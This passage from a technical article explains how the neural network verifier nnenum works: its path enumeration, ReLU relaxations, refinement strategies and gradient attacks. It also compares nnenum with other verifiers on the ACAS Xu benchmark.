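| Network 4-2 | Safe | 597 s | 125 s | 4.8 |
| Network 5-9 | Unsafe | 61 s | 1 s | About 60 |
| Network 2-9 | Unsafe | 94 s | 2 s | About 50 |
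| Network 1-6 | Unsafe | 175 s | 19 s | 9 |
| Network 1-3 | Unsafe | 26 s | 21 s | 1.2 |
| Network 3-6 | Unsafe | 2 s | 5 s | 0.4 |

(The 597 seconds for network 4-2 are from the tests of individual optimizations. The 655 seconds in the scaling test are for the same instance on the same laptop, and the difference may be overhead in the parallel version or ordinary variation between runs.)

Six cores can't do 50 times as much work as one, so the parallel program must have done less work before it found a violation. Suppose a network has 1,000 paths, and only paths 501 to 520 lead to a violation. One thread working in order has to process 501 paths. If a second thread starts at path 501, it finds a violation on its first path, and the two threads finish in about 1/500 of the time. Multiple threads search different parts of the input box at once, which makes up for the main weakness of depth-first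 search.

The slowdown on network 3-6 may occur because each thread runs more slowly when 12 share the machine. On safe instances, 12 threads together do about 4.8 times the work of one, so each runs at about 40% of the speed of a single thread running alone. If the first thread would soon have found the violation on its own, and the other 11 don't find one sooner, the answer takes 2.5 times as long, which is enough to turn two seconds into five. A thread might also put the state that leads to the violation in the queue, where it has to wait.

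Small differences in timing determine which thread takes work first, and therefore how the sets are distributed among threads. A second run could therefore take quite a different time on the same unsafe instance. The safe instances are better for judging how well the parallel version scales.

### Searching where a violation is most likely

Depth-first search ignores where violations might be, which was normal for a long time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* distinguishes a verifier's search strategy, which picks the next subproblem, from its branching rule, which decides how to split it. It notes that the well-known verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ReluVal and Neurify had no particular search strategy and simply worked through their subproblems.

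Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups of researchers, try to do better. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, present a program called Oliva. It belongs to the branch-and-bound family, which runs a fast approximate verifier on the whole problem, splits a neuron if the result is inconclusive, and tries again on each half. For each subproblem, the approximate verifier returns a number $\hat p$, a lower bound on how far the outputs stay from violating the property. If $\hat p$ is positive, the subproblem is safe. If it is negative, there may be a violation, or the approximation may just be too loose. Oliva ranks the inconclusive subproblems by the score

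$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}},$$

where the depth is the number of neurons split so far, $K$ is the number of ReLUs in the network, $\hat p_{\min}$ normalizes the bounds, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, by default 0.5. The second term favors subproblems that look furthest from safe. The first term favors subproblems with many splits behind them. Each split removes some approximation, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation.

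In the paper's small example, the first split gives two subproblems with bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva continues with the subproblem whose bound is −2 and finds a real counterexample after five calls to the approximate verifier, compared with seven for breadth-first search.

A ranking like this can be wrong, and a greedy search would then stay in the wrong branch for a long time. Oliva's second variant sometimes picks a branch at random, often at first and more rarely later. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score but adds a bonus for neglected branches, a technique from Monte Carlo tree search.

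Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their results for the five networks add up to 276 problems solved by breadth-first search and 539 by the greedy version of Oliva. The largest speedup was about 80 times, but the median was 2.2 times. As with nnenum, most of the benefit was on unsafe instances. Among problems that both methods solved, the average speedup on each network ranged from 1.3 to 6 times for unsafe instances and from 0.8 to 1.5 times for safe ones.

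These comparisons use breadth-first search as the baseline, so they don't show how much a program that already searches depth-first would gain. Zhang and colleagues' test of different $\lambda$ values offers some evidence. On a sample of 25 problems from one network, Oliva's average speedup over breadth-first search was 4.69 with the default $\lambda = 0.5$ and 4.13 with $\lambda = 1$, where the score depends on depth alone and the search is close to depth-first. On this small sample, going deep accounts for most of the gain, and the bound $\hat p$ adds a little more.

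Fukuda and colleagues were surprised to also find a speedup on safe instances of one of their larger networks. They think the new order probably led the program to choose better neurons to split, so it needed fewer subproblems. Exact enumeration can't benefit this way, because a safe network has the same paths in any order.

nnenum's exact mode couldn't use Oliva's score without some changes. A set halfway through the network has a depth but no $\hat p$, because computing one requires an approximation of all the remaining layers. That becomes possible only when a search mixes splitting with approximation. nnenum does have another way to find violations sooner, which doesn't depend on the order of the paths. According to the code's page, it can run attacks from a library called foolbox during the search. These look for a bad input directly, and one success is enough to end the run.

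## When does nnenum approximate a neuron instead of splitting on it?

Exact mode splits at every undecided neuron, whatever the property, which is wasteful when the outputs stay far from the unsafe set. For example, ACAS Xu property 1 fails only if the "clear of conflict" score exceeds 1,500. Bak and colleagues note that the score on network 1-1 always stays below 1. A much cruder analysis would be enough to prove the property there, but exact mode still follows every path to the end before it returns "safe".

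nnenum can therefore also approximate. It takes a set partway through the network, replaces each remaining undecided ReLU with a simple convex shape, and checks whether the resulting outputs avoid the unsafe set. If they do, every path that the set would have split into is safe, and the program can drop them all at once. If they don't, the program splits the set and works on smaller pieces. In his 2020 talk, Bak presented this as a choice between splitting and approximating at each undecided neuron, and remarked that neither is always best. The hard part is knowing when an approximation is likely to succeed, because a failed one is wasted time.

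### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's input $x$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. If we plot the output $y$ against $x$, the ReLU is a bent line from $(l, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The triangle relaxation is the triangle with these three corners:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

The triangle is the tightest convex overapproximation of a single ReLU, because no smaller convex set contains the bent line. It still includes outputs that the neuron never produces. For example, with $l = -1$ and $u = 2$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to $2/3$.

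Triangles combine conveniently with star sets, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) points out, because all three conditions are linear inequalities. The program adds one new variable $\beta$ to stand for the neuron's output. The neuron's input is $c_n + r_n \cdot \alpha$, as before, so the three conditions become

$$-\beta \le 0, \qquad r_n \cdot \alpha - \beta \le -c_n, \qquad \beta - \lambda\, r_n \cdot \alpha \le \lambda\,(c_n - l), \qquad \text{with } \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

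The program adds them to the list that defines the polytope $P$. It then sets $c_n$ and row $n$ of $G$ to zero and adds a column to $G$ for $\beta$, with a 1 in row $n$ and zeros elsewhere. In later layers, the program handles $\beta$ like any other variable.

A split produces two sets, each with one more constraint and no new variables. A triangle keeps one set but adds a variable and three constraints to it, so after 50 approximated neurons an ACAS Xu star set has 55 variables instead of five, and 150 extra constraints. The linear programs (LPs) therefore get slower as the set moves through the network. The variable counts that Antal and colleagues reported for property 4 imply that their approximate analysis approximated between 28 and 97 neurons, compared with roughly 9 to 14 splits on each exact path. Some of the extra neurons really are undecided, because the whole input box lies on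 both sides of more neurons than any small piece of it does. The rest come from approximation error, which can make a neuron look undecided when it isn't.

### Zonotopes of three slopes

A zonotope can't represent a triangle, but it can enclose the bent line in a parallelogram with two vertical sides. For any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the line $y = \lambda x$ touches the ReLU at $x = 0$ and lies below it everywhere else. (With slope 0 or 1 the two also coincide along one whole piece.) The ReLU is highest above this line at one of the two ends of the range, so the parallelogram is

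$$\lambda x \;\le\; y \;\le\; \lambda x + d, \qquad d = \max\bigl(-\lambda l,\ (1-\lambda)\,u\bigr).$$

To apply it, the program multiplies $c_n$ and row $n$ of the generator matrix by $\lambda$, adds $d/2$ to $c_n$, and adds a new generator with the entry $d/2$ in row $n$. This requires no LP, and neuron ranges in the next layer are still simple sums. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes the slope as an interpolation between the neuron's "off" state, $y = 0$, and its "on" state, $y = x$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the range $[-1, 1]$, where a slope of $1/2$ gives a parallelogram centered at $(0, 0.25)$.

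The area of the parallelogram is $(u - l)\,d$. One of the two terms inside the maximum rises with $\lambda$ and the other falls, so the area is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at $\lambda = u/(u-l)$, which is also the slope of the triangle's top edge.

The page for nnenum's code, *nnenum*, lists "three types of zonotopes" without defining them. They are most likely the parallelogram of least area and the two extremes, with slopes 0 and 1. For a neuron with input range $[-1, 2]$, the shapes compare as follows:

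| Shape | Lower edge | Upper edge | Range of outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 or $x$, whichever is larger | $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac23$ | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Zonotope, slope 2/3 (least area) | $\tfrac23 x$ | $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac23$ | −0.67 to 2 | 2 |
| Zonotope, slope 1 | $x$ | $x + 1$ | −1 to 3 | 3 |
| Zonotope, slope 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 6 |

The least-area zonotope always has twice the area of the triangle ($-lu$ compared with $-lu/2$). The range determines which of the other two is smaller. For $[-2, 1]$ their areas swap, to 6 for slope 1 and 3 for slope 0.

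Area is only a rough guide to usefulness, though. The flat zonotope has the largest area in the table, but it is the only one of the three that keeps the output from going negative. The steep one is best if a later layer computes $y - x$, whose true range is 0 to 1. Slope 1 gives exactly this range, while the least-area zonotope gives $-0.67$ to 1. Each parallelogram is exact in one direction, and it is hard to know in advance which direction the property will depend on.

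In 2023 nnenum gained another option, which its team describes in the competition report by Brix and colleagues. It uses a single lower and a single upper bound for each neuron, similar to two earlier verification methods, DeepPoly and CROWN. The two edges needn't be parallel. The upper edge can be the top of the triangle, and the lower edge can be either $y = 0$ or $y = x$. For the range $[-1, 2]$, the area is 3 with $y = 0$ and 1.5 with $y = x$, and the $y = x$ area is smaller than that of any of the zonotopes. The developers of another tool, Debona, had made the same change to their bounds two years earlier. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives their reason, which was that a lower bound of zero may be better than one that is negative over much of the input space.

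### What approximation alone can prove

Bak and colleagues tested pure approximation on the 180 ACAS Xu instances, using a mode of NNV that pushes a single star set through the network and never splits it. It proved 68 instances safe, about half of the 135 that are. It could not resolve the 45 unsafe instances because an overapproximation can't confirm a violation.

Nor did it save much time on the instances it could prove, because exact enumeration was quick on those too. The largest difference was on property 3 with network 3-3, where approximation took 1.2 seconds and exact enumeration took 3.1. Zonotopes on their own have strictly more error than NNV's star sets, so Bak and colleagues didn't expect tools built on them to do well on ACAS Xu, and they didn't run the test. The developers of *NNV* came to a similar view of their own zonotope mode: it is very fast but very conservative, and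 usually the more efficient choice only for very small input sets. (A very small set leaves few neurons undecided, so there is little to approximate.)

These results are possible because several triangles together can be quite loose. Each triangle is the tightest possible shape only for one neuron at a time, as Bak points out in 2021 slides for the Stony Brook AI Institute. The relaxation allows each neuron's output to take any value in its own triangle, regardless of the other neurons' outputs.

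The four-neuron network from earlier shows how this happens. Over the whole input box, two of its neurons are undecided: the first in layer one, with range $[-1.061, 0.707]$, and the last, with range $[-0.354, 1.414]$. At the input $(1, 2)$, the first neuron outputs 0, but its triangle allows anything up to 0.141. The last neuron outputs 1.414 there either way. The triangles therefore allow $y_1 + y_2$ to be as large as 1.556, although the network's actual sum never exceeds 1.414.

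Zonotopes do worse. In exact mode, the first neuron of layer two is always on, because its input is the output of another ReLU. But the least-area zonotope extends below zero, so the computed range of this neuron's input is $[-0.424, 0.707]$. The neuron now looks undecided, and the program has to approximate it as well, which adds more error. This effect matters a great deal in deeper networks.

| Analysis of the whole input box | Largest $y_1 + y_2$ | Largest $y_1 - y_2$ |
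|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Triangles | 1.556 | 0.707 |
| Least-area zonotope | 1.768 | 0.902 |
| Zonotope, slope 0 | 2.121 | 0.707 |
| Zonotope, slope 1 | 3.182 | 2.828 |

Loose ranges in one layer make more neurons look undecided in the next. The program approximates those too, which loosens the ranges further. The 2021 paper *nnenum* calls this a cascade of overapproximation error. The effect is small with two layers but can grow in deeper networks such as ACAS Xu, which have six layers of 50 neurons each.

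### When refinement makes things slower

The classic remedy for an approximation that is too loose is to refine it only where necessary. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed this idea in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (CEGAR) to verify finite-state systems automatically. CEGAR starts with a small abstract model and examines any counterexample the model produces. If the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the real system can't behave that way, it is used to refine the model.

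For a ReLU network the loop looks like this:

1. Approximate every undecided neuron and compare the outputs with the unsafe set.
2. If they don't overlap, the set is safe.
3. If they do, take an input from the overlap and run it through the real network. If its output is unsafe, the program has found a violation and can stop.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Split the set at one of the approximated neurons, and start again on each half.

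In the four-neuron network, suppose the unsafe set is $y_1 \ge 0.3$ and $y_2 \ge 0.6$. The network is safe, but as we saw, no single convex set can prove it. With triangles, the analysis allows the unsafe output $(0.4, 0.8)$ for the input $(1, 1)$. The real output is $(0, 0.707)$, so the counterexample is spurious. nnenum then splits at the first neuron, which gives the regions A and B from before. B is safe because $y_1$ is always 0 there. In A, the last neuron is still undecided, but even with a triangle there, an unsafe output would need $x_1$ to be at least 1.10, and the input box only goes up to 1. A is therefore safe too, and nnenum finishes after three analyses, the failed one on the whole box and one on each region.

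Exact enumeration also needed three checks here, one for each path, so CEGAR saves no work. It does worse if it splits at the last neuron first. The half where that neuron is off is safe, because $y_2$ is 0 there. The other half is nearly as hard as the original problem, so its analysis fails too, and CEGAR has to split again at the first neuron to get an answer. In total, it runs five analyses, two of which fail.

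The simplest rule mentioned in Bak's slides is to refine at the first neuron. A spurious counterexample gives better clues about which neuron to split. In the example, the first output differs from its true value by 0.4 and the second by only 0.093, which correctly suggests splitting the first neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples to make this choice.

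*nnenum* reports that applying abstraction refinement directly to neural networks reduces performance, and attributes this to the cascade. This makes sense because CEGAR begins with the whole input set, where the approximation is loosest and takes the most computation, since the most neurons are undecided and each one adds a variable or a generator. According to the slides, a potential downside of CEGAR is that the approximate analysis often fails and can take a long time. A failed attempt shows only that the program must split, which exact mode would have done anyway.

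Other researchers have had better results with refinement. Link built a CEGAR method on star sets, with heuristics for choosing which approximations to replace with exact computation, and found that it can be faster than exact analysis alone. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) shrinks the network itself, restores parts of it as needed, and passes the smaller network to an existing exact verifier. This cut verification time by up to 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet. Those are best cases, and Marabou had more time to save because it was much slower than nnenum's exact mode on most ACAS Xu instances. Still, these results suggest that the problem is with the simplest way of refining from the top, much more than with refinement in general.

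### Cheap attempts first

nnenum reduces the cost of failure in several ways. One is to use more than one zonotope. A pass with a zonotope takes so little time compared with a star set that the program can run all three types together, which Bak's slides call "multi-abstraction analysis". If any one of the three avoids the unsafe set, the set is safe.

In the table above, the flat zonotope gives the exact maximum of $y_1 - y_2$, and the least-area one gives the better bound on $y_1 + y_2$. Only the flat zonotope can prove safety when outputs with $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0.8$ are unsafe, and only the least-area one can when outputs with $y_1 + y_2 \ge 2$ are unsafe.

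The bounds from zonotopes run side by side can also be combined. A neuron's true range lies inside the range from each zonotope, so it also lies inside the overlap of all three. The flat zonotope shows that the first neuron of layer two never receives a negative value, so the least-area zonotope doesn't need its second approximation, and its bound on $y_1 + y_2$ falls from 1.768 to 1.556. Together, the zonotopes now match the triangles on both quantities in the table, without the program solving any LPs. This is unlikely to happen often in a large network, but it shows how shared bounds can stop a cascade early.

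The slides also describe "multi-round analysis", in which nnenum tries zonotopes first and uses star sets with triangles only if the zonotopes fail. A star-set round needs LPs to find the ranges of the neurons and one more for the final check, and the LPs grow with every triangle. The zonotope round lets nnenum skip these LPs on easy sets and adds only a little to the total computation on hard ones.

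A time limit covers the remaining case, in which a star-set round takes too long. If the approximation runs out of time, the program treats it as a failure and splits the set. Giving up on an approximation is always sound, because the program only uses one to conclude that a set is safe. If a single LP takes too long, the program can also use the zonotope's looser range for that neuron and continue the attempt. The 2021 competition report mentions that nnenum's LP time limits had been tuned for ACAS Xu that year.

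If the time limit is too short, nnenum abandons approximations that would soon have succeeded and enumerates thousands of paths instead, while a limit that is too long wastes time on approximations that fail anyway. The best value depends on the network, the property and the speed of the machine, so a limit tuned for ACAS Xu may work poorly elsewhere.

Approximating neurons doesn't affect completeness, because every failed attempt at approximation leads to a split, and a set can only split as many times as there are neurons left in the network. In the worst case, nnenum does the full exact enumeration plus all the failed attempts.

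### Starting from the tips of the tree

The faster rounds reduce the time lost to each failure, and nnenum uses execution-guided overapproximation (EGO) to reduce the number of failures. CEGAR begins with the whole input set and works toward smaller pieces. EGO instead keeps splitting until it has verified one branch of the search tree, and only then begins to approximate, starting from the leaves.

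In the four-neuron network, with $y_1 \ge 0.3$ and $y_2 \ge 0.6$ as the unsafe set, suppose the search follows the center of the box, $(0.75, 1)$. The first neuron splits the set. The center lies in region B, which reaches the output without another split and is safe. The program then takes region A from the waiting list and approximates it with a triangle at the last neuron, which succeeds. EGO needs two analyses, both successful, while CEGAR and exact mode each need three.

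This fits well with depth-first search, which leaves one postponed set on the waiting list for each split along the first branch. The most recent set is the smallest and has the fewest layers left to go through, so an approximation is most likely to succeed on it. The program then works back through the list, trying approximations on larger and larger sets. The oldest may be half of the entire input set.

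A slightly bigger tree shows when this order saves work. Suppose three neurons can split the input set and every path meets all three, so there are eight paths, all of them safe. Suppose also that when an approximation fails, both methods split the set and try each half. (This rule is a simplification, because Bak's slides give only the outline of EGO.) The table counts every analysis of a set, including exact checks of complete paths.

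| Where approximation succeeds | Exact mode | CEGAR | EGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole input set | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| On every set without one particular "hard" path, and EGO starts on that path | 8 | 7 (3 failed) | 4 |
| The same, but EGO starts in the other half of the tree | 8 | 7 (3 failed) | 8 (2 failed) |
| Nowhere, so that only complete paths succeed | 8 | 15 (7 failed) | 12 (4 failed) |

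In the second row, CEGAR's approximation fails on the whole set, then on the half containing the hard path, then on the quarter containing it. EGO splits without approximating until it reaches the hard path, checks that path exactly, and then verifies the other seven paths with three approximations, on sets of one, two and four paths.

CEGAR is better when the whole set is easy to prove, because it finishes immediately, while EGO first makes three unnecessary splits. When approximation never succeeds, exact mode is better than both. EGO avoids the failed approximations along its first branch, but it separately checks some small sets that CEGAR might have proved together.

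The counts understate EGO's advantage in one respect, because they weight every analysis equally. CEGAR's failures come at the top of the tree, where the approximation covers the whole network and the most neurons are undecided. An approximation from a tip starts partway through the network with an exact star set, so it takes less work and errors build up over fewer layers.

EGO also does well on unsafe networks. If the first branch contains a violation, EGO finds it with one exact check, whereas CEGAR may go through three failed approximations before it gets there. (It may also get lucky, if the first counterexample it tests turns out to be real.)

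With the combined method, nnenum verified every ACAS Xu instance in the 2020 competition in under ten seconds, according to the code's page. The exact mode had needed up to 408 seconds on properties 1 to 4 alone, running on the laptop with 12 threads. Those figures come from different settings, and the competition version had other improvements, so they don't measure the effect of EGO alone. But the gap is so large that approximation was probably replacing much of the enumeration, at least on instances such as those of property 1.

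Bak and colleagues had expected approximation to matter even more for image networks. They ran exact mode on some with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and it succeeded when the permitted change to the image was small enough. For larger changes, the number of paths grew too fast. They concluded that path enumeration was the wrong approach for such networks and that approximation with refinement would probably work best. But on ACAS Xu, enumerating millions of paths one by one was sometimes faster than using existing refinement methods, and they took this as a sign that those methods could be improved a lot.

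### Looking for a violation directly

Approximation can only help prove safety. For unsafe networks, nnenum can optionally run adversarial attacks from foolbox. These attacks usually follow a gradient. They compute how the output changes when each input changes slightly, move the input in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeat.

Suppose outputs with $y_2 \ge 1$ are unsafe in the four-neuron network, and the attack starts from the center of the input box, where $y_2$ is 0.530. There, $y_2$ rises by 0.707 for each unit increase in either input, so the attack increases both inputs as far as the box allows and reaches $(1, 2)$, where $y_2$ is 1.414. The program runs this input through the network to confirm the violation, and so finds a counterexample without solving an LP or splitting a set.

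An attack can fail because it starts from a bad point. At $(0.6, 0.1)$, for instance, the last neuron is off, so $y_2$ is 0 and small changes to the input don't affect it. The gradient is zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. A failed attack is therefore not evidence that the network is safe. This is one reason to combine attacks with a tree search, as nnenum can. The search keeps producing new regions, and each could supply a starting point where different neurons are on.

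Other verifiers also pair the two kinds of search. Charon, by Dillig, Chaudhuri and others, combines gradient-based attacks with proofs by approximation, and it learns from data how to guide the proof search. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than nnenum's because it is complete only up to a small tolerance $\delta$. In both tools, an attack may end the run early if the network is unsafe. If the network is safe, the time spent on attacks is wasted, and the proof has to come from splitting and approximation.

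## How did exact enumeration compare with other verifiers in 2020?

With every optimization enabled and 12 threads, nnenum's exact mode finished each of the 180 ACAS Xu instances in under ten minutes. Bak and colleagues ran three other verifiers on the same instances and laptop, and none of them finished all 180 within that time. The comparison is now dated, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists nnenum 11th among 13 tools.

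The three other verifiers were Marabou, Neurify and NNV. Marabou is a faster successor to Reluplex and uses the same modified simplex method. Neurify computes linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the network's inputs, and splits the neurons that matter most when the bounds are too loose. NNV is the original MATLAB program for exact path enumeration with star sets. A fourth tool, ERAN, supported only one ACAS Xu property at the time, so it appears only in a later test. It encloses the outputs with zonotopes and passes what it can't prove to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear programs (LPs) where some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1, for a neuron that is off or on.

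A tally of the full results gives these numbers of instances finished within ten minutes:

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, exact mode | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV, exact mode | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Wherever more than one tool finished, the verdicts agreed.

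### Property 1, where rough bounds are enough

Neurify was faster than nnenum on all 45 instances of property 1. On network 1-1, Neurify took 0.1 seconds and nnenum took 10 seconds. The whole property took Neurify a little under five minutes and nnenum 78 minutes.

The reason is that the network's outputs are far from the unsafe set. The "clear of conflict" score on network 1-1 stays below 1, and the limit is 1,500. Any upper bound below the limit proves the property, so Neurify's bound can be a thousand times too high and still suffice, but nnenum's exact mode still follows every path.

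Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), encloses an undecided ReLU between the same two parallel lines as the least-area zonotope. It writes both lines as formulas in the network's inputs and carries them forward, so the bounds in later layers depend on the same inputs. If the resulting bounds don't prove the property, Neurify looks for the approximated neurons with the largest effect on the output, splits on those first, and calls an LP solver on each half.

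Neurify probably needed that refinement on some instances of property 1 too, because it took 47 seconds on network 4-8, which is far too long for a single pass through 300 neurons.

Bak and colleagues concede that Neurify is the clear winner on property 1, but they call the property's meaning strange. Only the order of the five scores determines the advisory, so a limit on the absolute value of one score has no direct bearing on what the aircraft does. That seems a fair complaint about property 1 as a safety requirement, but the property is still informative as a test of verifiers, since a user may well want to prove something that holds by a wide margin.

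### Properties 2 to 4

Without property 1, the comparison looks quite different. Going by the rounded times, the two fastest tools finished this many of the remaining 135 instances:

| Time per instance | Neurify | nnenum, exact mode |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | 96 | 83 |
| 10 seconds | 118 | 126 |
| 100 seconds | 126 | 134 |
| 600 seconds | 128 | 135 |

Bak and colleagues put the crossover at about two seconds and consider the slower instances the more interesting ones. (The counts don't mean that nnenum won every slow instance. On property 2 with network 1-7, for example, Neurify took 6 seconds and nnenum took 17.)

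All seven of Neurify's timeouts were on property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is not the highest of the five scores. Two of the seven networks, 4-2 and 3-3, are safe. nnenum followed all 484,555 paths through 4-2 in 125 seconds and finished 3-3 in 83 seconds. To prove these networks safe, a verifier must separate scores that may be close together, and rough bounds can't do that until the input set is split into many small pieces. So Neurify has to do much of the splitting that exact enumeration does, and its bounds still contain some error on each piece.

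The other five are unsafe, and nnenum took 1 to 24 seconds to find a violation in each. But on 29 other unsafe instances of property 2, Neurify found a violation in each within 0.2 seconds, before nnenum had finished loading. Neurify tended either to succeed almost immediately or to struggle.

Property 3 shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Neurify was faster on many of its instances, but it took 151 seconds on network 3-6, where nnenum took one second. Across all 45 instances, Neurify needed about 450 seconds and nnenum about 93.

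The ten-minute limit also affects the score. With a one-hour limit, Wang and colleagues reported no timeouts for Neurify in 178 ACAS Xu checks. The seven timeouts are evidence that Neurify was slow on those instances, but it would probably have finished at least some of them with more time.

### Property 9 and the same 338,600 paths

The remaining ACAS Xu properties each concern one network and check that it behaves consistently in one region of inputs. Bak and colleagues let these runs go past ten minutes. Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the tool has no result:

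| Property | Network | Verdict | nnenum, exact mode | ERAN | Neurify | NNV, exact mode | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1-1 | Safe | 13 | – | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | 1-1 | Safe | 67 | – | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | 1-1 | Safe | 76 | – | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | 1-9 | Unsafe | 5,948 | – | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | 2-9 | Unsafe | 0.7 | – | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | 3-3 | Safe | 88 | 318 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
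| 10 | 4-5 | Safe | 12 | – | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

Property 9 is the only one that all five tools finished. On it, nnenum was 3.6 times as fast as ERAN, 4.5 times as fast as Neurify, 143 times as fast as NNV and 173 times as fast as Marabou.

The comparison with NNV is the most useful because NNV and nnenum perform the same enumeration, and both reported 338,600 paths. NNV processed about 27 paths per second and nnenum about 3,800. The whole difference in runtime therefore comes from the time spent on each path and how well each program uses the processor.

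The timings for properties 3 and 4 don't support MATLAB as the reason NNV was slower than nnenum. On property 3 with network 3-2, NNV needed 247 seconds, while nnenum needed 578 seconds with one thread and none of its optimizations. The optimizations cut nnenum's single-thread time to 36 seconds, mainly by reducing the number of LPs it had to solve, and running on 12 threads cut the time to 8 seconds.

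Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that Reluplex proved property 9 in 99,634 seconds (almost 28 hours) with 227,002 case splits. Exact enumeration needs more splits, 338,599, to produce its 338,600 paths. But Reluplex took almost half a second per split on average, while nnenum made several thousand splits per second. The tools ran on different machines, but the machines' speeds did not differ by a factor of a thousand.

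Bak and colleagues quote Ken McMillan, a researcher in model checking: "Engineering matters: you can't properly evaluate a technique without an efficient implementation." They argue that if NNV had been the only implementation of path enumeration, anyone looking at property 9 would have concluded that approximation with refinement was far better. *NNV* reports results that point toward the same conclusion. On property 3, ReluVal, the slower predecessor of Neurify, took 416 seconds in total, and NNV's exact mode took 1,371.

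The same lesson applies to nnenum's lead. The page for ETH Zurich's *ERAN* gives later timings for all ten properties, including 9 seconds for property 9. ERAN ran on different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 318 seconds to 9.

### Properties 7 and 8

On property 7, however, nnenum took 99 minutes to find a violation, while Neurify took 13. The property requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and its input set is the whole input space. Neurify can rule out a large part of that space with a single bound, whereas nnenum must go through every path in that part.

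Bak and colleagues report hundreds of millions of paths for this run, which is hard to reconcile with its time of 5,948 seconds. At the rate for property 9, that is enough time for about 23 million paths, so either the paths were much quicker to process here or the reported count is too high.

On property 8, which also fails, nnenum finished in 0.7 seconds and Neurify took 64 seconds. Depth-first search evidently found a violation on one of its first paths. Times on unsafe networks are erratic, so neither result measures general speed well.

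### Was the comparison fair?

The most serious objection is overfitting. Bak and colleagues chose nnenum's optimizations by timing them on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, then compared nnenum with other tools on the same instances. An optimization that helps only on these networks would look like a general improvement.

They acknowledge the risk and give three replies. The instances are varied, including safe and unsafe cases with original verification times from seconds to days. The networks are similar in size and number of inputs to others used in control tasks. There was also a practical limit, because the measurements already took more than five days.

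The questions do vary, but they are all about 45 networks with the same architecture. The second reply is stronger, as long as the conclusion is limited to small control networks. It doesn't support conclusions about networks with hundreds of inputs, where contracting the zonotope's domain, for instance, would work less well.

Bak and colleagues did not use properties 5 to 10 to choose the optimizations, so these properties partly test whether the optimizations generalize. Neurify was faster on five of the seven runs, though only by a second on property 5. nnenum's lead over NNV and Marabou was as large as before. The optimizations clearly carried over to new properties of the same networks, but nnenum's lead over Neurify was less secure.

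Overfitting is also a problem for the rival tools, most visibly ERAN. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) divided the input set of property 9 into 6,300 equal regions and verified each one separately. ERAN's code fixed this number specifically for property 9. Bak and colleagues object that the 318 seconds don't include the time it took to find the number. Later competitions had rules to address such tuning. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that participants had to choose their tools' parameters before the final test sets were public.

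Start-up time counted against nnenum. In the 0.6 seconds that Python takes to start, Neurify, a compiled program, could already verify 80 instances. On property 4, nnenum took about 61 seconds in total and Neurify about 29, but 27 of nnenum's 61 seconds were start-up. Without them, the two would be nearly even. (The 2026 competition measures each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusts the time limits to match. It also gives no bonus for speed.)

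Bak and colleagues' point about verifiers that used Gurobi instead of a free solver applies to ERAN. It doesn't explain any of the results against Neurify, which solved its LPs with lp_solve, also a free program. Unlike nnenum, Neurify also rounds its bounds outward to guard against floating-point errors.

Marabou might have finished more instances in its ordinary mode. Bak and colleagues ran it in a parallel mode that divides the input set among workers, with the arguments its developers suggest, and describe this mode as faster. In the experiments in *NNV*, on four cores, the parallel mode was slower. It took 111,880 seconds in total on property 3, compared with 19,466 for the ordinary mode, and about three times as long as the ordinary mode on property 4. Even so, the ordinary mode's total for property 3 is about 200 times nnenum's.

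There is little sign that rerunning Neurify on the laptop put it at a disadvantage. It took 393 seconds on property 9, where its developers had reported 921, and 804 seconds on property 7, where they had reported 564. Running the tools on one machine also corrected an earlier claim about ERAN's speed. Singh and colleagues had reported that ERAN took 227 seconds on property 9 and was more than four times as fast as Neurify, which is consistent with Neurify's published time. On the laptop, ERAN was only about 1.2 times as fast.

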